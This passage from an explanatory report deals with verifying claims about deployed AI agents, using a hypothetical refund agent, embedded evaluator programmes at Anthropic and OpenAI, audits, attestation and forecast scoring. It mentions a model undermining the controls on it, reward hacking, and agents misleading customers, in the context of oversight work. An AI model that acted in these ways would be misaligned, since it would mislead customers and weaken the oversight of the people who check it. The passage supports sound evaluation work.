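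Level 1 is still useful for finding contradictions, such as when a policy allows an agent only to read records but its credentials let it change them. The vendor's 600 conversations would put the refund agent's claim at Level 2.

Even at Level 3, a buyer can't compare two agents, because each was tested in a different environment. Hsu and colleagues therefore add a separate *comparability flag*. To earn it, an agent must be tested in a shared reference environment by an independent assessor, who uses hidden scenarios and changes them regularly. The flag adds no assurance about how the agent will behave in its real setting. A refund agent might do well with the reference environment's clear warranty terms and badly with the retailer's vague ones. The retailer could use flagged results to draw up a shortlist, then ask for Level 2 or 3 evidence about its own deployment.

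A Profile can have different levels for its four parts (autonomy, domain, actions and controls), and the weakest one sets the headline:

headline level = lowest of the four levels

If an assessor has verified the refund agent's $200 spending limit but the vendor has only asserted which requests the agent handles, the headline rating is Level 1. None of the four rated parts covers honesty, so a value disclosure would need a fifth rating for the honesty frequency. Otherwise a vendor could advertise Level 3 for its spending limit beside an honesty figure that nobody had tested.

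The levels grade independence and rigour, not realism, so an outside assessor who ran 600 easy conversations would still produce a Level 3 result. Hsu and colleagues also do not specify what qualifies an assessor, which conflicts of interest should rule one out, or whether a registry should recheck a sample of Profiles. Until somebody settles these points, a buyer has to judge each assessor individually.

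### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest recent experiments in outside checking concern AI developers rather than the businesses that build on their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's conditions include that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

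METR wrote its earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on weaker terms. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

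With deeper access, METR learned more but could publish less of what it learned. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe what important evidence was missing. Readers can't check this evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's reading of it, which is still better than having only Anthropic's word.

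The access produced a second opinion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

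Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the assignment closest to a value disclosure. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward-hacking. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI can decline Transluce's requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report.

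*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

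Critics think OpenAI has not given evaluators the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but considers Goodfire's role close to contract work.

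| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions, and METR can disclose them | No equity or financial dependence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say | Has worked with OpenAI on earlier studies |
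| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and tests | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Unpaid, but OpenAI approves the staff |

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a refund agent's failure rate, because customers and buyers would rely on a false figure in the meantime. An assessor could give the vendor a few days to dispute the count and then publish the rate before and after any fix.

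### Audits required by law

A developer can end a voluntary arrangement but can't opt out of a legal duty. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law of this kind on July 6, 2026 (Northern Public Radio, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires independent third parties to audit large developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

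It is unclear who will carry out the audits. The Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The delay until 2028 gives firms some time to train auditors, but if developers choose and pay the auditors, they could face the same pressure to be lenient as credit rating agencies.

The auditors will also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature given the state of the science, because AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She is writing about the danger that humans lose control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. The refund agent's claim about warranties is much easier to audit.

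None of these arrangements covers values in the sense that matters to the retailer. METR, Apollo and the Illinois auditors deal with severe risks and developers' safety practices. Transluce deals with deception, but only for OpenAI's models and tests. If Transluce found those tests sound, the retailer could trust OpenAI's published results more but would still know nothing about the vendor's system prompt. The vendor or the retailer would have to hire an assessor for the deployment itself. That job is much smaller, and the assessor could do it with the system prompt, the warranty records and a few hundred conversations.

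### Showing that the agent in use is the one tested

An assessor's report is of little use if the vendor runs a different agent from the one it tested. The simplest safeguard is a version record. For the refund agent, it would list the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions, return policy and hosting service, with the date of each change.

The vendor can protect the record with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one word of the system prompt changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the prompt from it. The vendor could show the prompt to the assessor in confidence and publish only the hash. If a dispute arose in March, the assessor could check whether the prompt on file was the one from December. In Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent would also carry a digital credential that refers to its Profile, so a payment system could check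 which deployment was calling it.

A record of this kind shows whether someone altered a file, but the vendor could still keep the approved prompt on file and run another. *Hardware-signed attestation* addresses this. A chip in the server calculates the hash of the software and instructions loaded there, then signs it with a secret key that the operator can't extract. An outsider verifies the signature and compares the hash with the published one. Chan suggests that AI developers use this to prove that the system prompt they run matches the one they published, but warns that it might slow their systems down. This use remains a proposal, so buyers can't yet expect it from a small software vendor.

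Attestation also leaves gaps. It covers only what the chip measures, which might include the system prompt but not the warranty database. The vendor could run the approved agent on one attested server and send most customers to a different server, unless the attested server signs every reply. A match proves that the agent is the one that was tested, but it doesn't prove that the test was realistic.

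The retailer can check for a substituted model without the vendor's help by comparing the agent's answers with those of the tested version. Suppose the tested version picks the first of two equally good delivery options 70% of the time. The retailer asks the agent in use the same question 200 times, and it picks the first option 50% of the time. If the assessor had also collected 200 answers from the tested version, the 20-point gap would be more than four times its standard error, and so unlikely to arise by chance.

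Such a comparison detects large changes more easily than small ones. If the new version picked the first option 72% of the time, the retailer would need about 4,000 answers from each version for a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison can also miss changes that the questions don't cover. For example, an added instruction not to mention warranties might have no effect on delivery choices. A dishonest vendor could recognise the questions and pass them to the approved version, and an honest one might get different results because of a harmless change in its hosting software. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for the version record and repeat the warranty test, but it doesn't prove fraud.

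### When a claim expires

Hsu and colleagues give each Profile both an end date and a list of changes that void it earlier. In their two worked examples, for a programming agent and for one that sorts alerts about financial crime, the claim lasts one month at most. Changes that would ordinarily void a Profile include:

- a new model, or new software around it, that could alter tested behaviour
- a new kind of task or a more consequential kind of action
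- wider access or a new accountable owner
- the removal of an important control
- new ways for agents to delegate work to one another

For a value disclosure, the vendor should also list changes to the system prompt and to the facts the agent must be honest about. If the retailer shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, more customers will miss it and the agent will have more occasions to mislead them, even though nobody has changed the agent.

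The end date protects against changes that nobody notices. A model supplier might update a model without changing its name, or customers might start asking about a product with an unusual warranty. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option that would revoke every Profile after a set number of days unless someone renewed it with fresh evidence. The work of renewal would then fall to the party that wants buyers to rely on the claim.

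A fault in shared software can void many claims at once. Suppose the vendor runs refund agents for 40 retailers on one platform, and each agent's Profile relies on the platform's $200 limit. If one agent gets past that limit, all 40 Profiles lapse. While the platform's limits hold, sharing it saves work, because one independent check of those limits serves all 40 retailers. That check would not show how honestly any of the agents deals with customers, so the vendor would still have to measure that for each deployment.

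An agent can keep running after a claim about it is voided. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a bank's supplier ships a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until a retest, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. The retailer could let the agent keep paying refunds during a suspension but send its refusals to a clerk. The old claim should stay on the public record, marked as withdrawn, with the date and reason.

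### What retesting costs

Hsu and colleagues expect Levels 1 and 2 to be inexpensive, Level 3 to cost more and comparable benchmarks to cost the most, but they give no prices. For the refund agent, most of the cost is in reading the conversations, since simulated customers are cheap. Reading 600 conversations takes 30 hours, which costs $750 at an assumed wage of $25 an hour.

The total depends on how often the vendor changes the agent. Twelve full tests a year take 360 hours ($9,000), while testing after every weekly update takes 1,560 hours ($39,000). An independent assessor would charge more, and a vendor whose agent is configured differently for 40 retailers would have to pay to test each configuration. Vendors would be tempted to call a change minor to avoid these costs.

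The vendor can save money by combining small changes into one monthly release and by using a shorter check for changes that seem unlikely to affect honesty, such as a new greeting. Suppose reviewers read 150 conversations after such a change, which takes 7.5 hours, and order a full retest if they find three or more misleading replies. If the rate of misleading replies had gone back up to 4 in 100, they would order the retest about 94% of the time. If the rate were still at the claimed limit of 1 in 200, they would order an unnecessary retest only about 4% of the time.

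With 40 short checks and 12 full tests a year, the reading would take 660 hours ($16,500). This saves time and money but would often miss smaller changes, because a doubling of the rate to 1 in 100 would trigger a full retest only about a fifth of the time. The rules should therefore always require a full test for a new model or a change to the refund instructions. Hsu and colleagues list the choice between full and partial retesting as an open research question.

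### Scoring the forecast

Suppose that January is over. The retailer paid people to read the conversations for all 4,000 difficult requests, and they found 50 misleading statements. The vendor had claimed an average of at most 20, so treating 20 as its forecast is the reading most favorable to the vendor.

error = observed ÷ predicted = 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5-fold

Counts of rare events vary by chance. If mistakes occur independently at an average of 20 a month, the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. The result of 50 was 30 above that average, which is 6.7 standard deviations. An agent that averaged 20 would make 50 or more mistakes in about 1 month in 80 million.

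Chance would still be a poor explanation if the mistakes were not independent or the readers were too strict. One confusing warranty page, for example, could mislead five customers in a row. If all the mistakes came in groups of five, the forecast would be four groups and the result ten, and chance would produce ten or more in a little under 1% of months. If the vendor successfully disputed ten of the 50 cases, 40 would remain, and an average of 20 independent mistakes would produce 40 or more only about once in 19,000 months.

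The retailer should also check whether the number of difficult requests matched the forecast. If returned Christmas presents had raised it from 4,000 to 8,000, the retailer should have expected 40 misleading statements at the promised rate of 1 in 200, and 50 or more would come up by chance about 7% of the time. The vendor would then have misjudged the number of requests rather than the agent's behavior. In this example there were 4,000 requests, as forecast, so the 50 misleading statements amount to a rate of 1.25% instead of the promised 0.5%.

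Bad luck in the vendor's original test can't explain the error either. At a true rate of 1.25%, 600 representative conversations would contain no failures only about once in 1,900 tests. Either the agent changed after the test, the test conversations were easier than real ones, or the original readers missed failures. If the hashes in the version record still match, the test was probably at fault.

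### Whom to believe

A single error doesn't tell a buyer much about a vendor, since even OpenAI's deployment simulation got some forecasts badly wrong. A record of many forecasts can show whether a vendor's errors all point the same way. Suppose that a public registry contained these invented results for four earlier retailers, in misleading statements per 50,000 requests:

| Earlier retailer | Refund agent's vendor: forecast | Observed | Competitor: forecast | Observed |
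|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 66 | 40 | 44 |
| Second | 25 | 60 | 40 | 36 |
| Third | 20 | 46 | 40 | 50 |
| Fourth | 40 | 100 | 40 | 38 |

The refund agent's vendor forecast too low every time, and its results were typically 2.35 times its forecasts. The competitor missed in both directions, and its results averaged only about 4% above its forecasts. If the vendor now forecasts 20 misleading statements for the retailer and the competitor forecasts 35, the retailer can multiply each forecast by that company's usual ratio of results to forecasts. This gives about 47 misleading statements for the vendor's agent and 36 for the competitor's, so the competitor's agent is probably more honest despite its higher published figure.

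This correction works only if the next error resembles the earlier ones. Four results are a short record, and a vendor that has since repaired its test deserves a chance to show the improvement. New companies have no record, so a registry could list their forecasts as unproven and require a higher assurance level until they build one.

Vendors could also make their record look good by forecasting 200 misleading statements and then recording only 50. Scoring errors in both directions discourages this, since a forecast that is four times too high counts as a fourfold error. Competition also discourages it, because a buyer who believed the forecast of 200 would go elsewhere. A vendor should therefore publish its best estimate as well as an upper limit. If it sets its limits at 95% confidence, about 1 result in 20 should exceed them. If 4 of 12 results exceeded their limits, either the limits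 were too low or the vendor had bad luck, which would happen about 1 time in 450.

The registry has to record each forecast before the period begins and keep the ones that vendors later withdraw, so that vendors can't hide failed forecasts. An independent party must also supply the observed counts, or at least recheck a sample, because a vendor that overlooks its agent's misleading replies will appear to forecast well.

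### Corrections and penalties

After January, the vendor should withdraw the claim of 20 and publish the observed figure of 50. If the deployment hasn't changed, the 95% confidence interval for the monthly average is about 37 to 66. The vendor should also tell every other retailer that relied on the same test. The retailer in this case should offer the 50 customers whatever they were due. Both can act before anyone establishes who was at fault.

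The penalty should depend partly on the cause. If the hashes show that the vendor changed the system prompt in December without announcing it, a heavy penalty is fair because the vendor could easily have kept the rule. If the deployed agent was the one tested and the vendor followed the agreed method, the better remedy is to replace the easy test conversations with cases drawn from January's records. A vendor that finds and reports its own error should get a smaller penalty than one whose customer finds it, since otherwise vendors would do better not to look for errors.

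The contract could make compensation automatic by requiring the vendor to pay the retailer $200 for every misleading statement beyond the 30th in a month. An agent that kept to the claim would rarely reach 30. For January, the vendor would owe $4,000. Neither side would have to prove intent, but that amount might be too little to deter a false claim that earned the vendor much more.

The vendor should have to pass a stricter test before it can publish a claim of 20 again. An outside assessor, chosen by the retailer, could run 600 new conversations based on January's difficult requests. If the agent misled nobody, the rule of three would again put its rate below 1 in 200, this time at Level 3. If it misled even one customer, the 95% upper limit would rise to about 32 a month, and the vendor would have to publish the higher figure or pay for a longer test.
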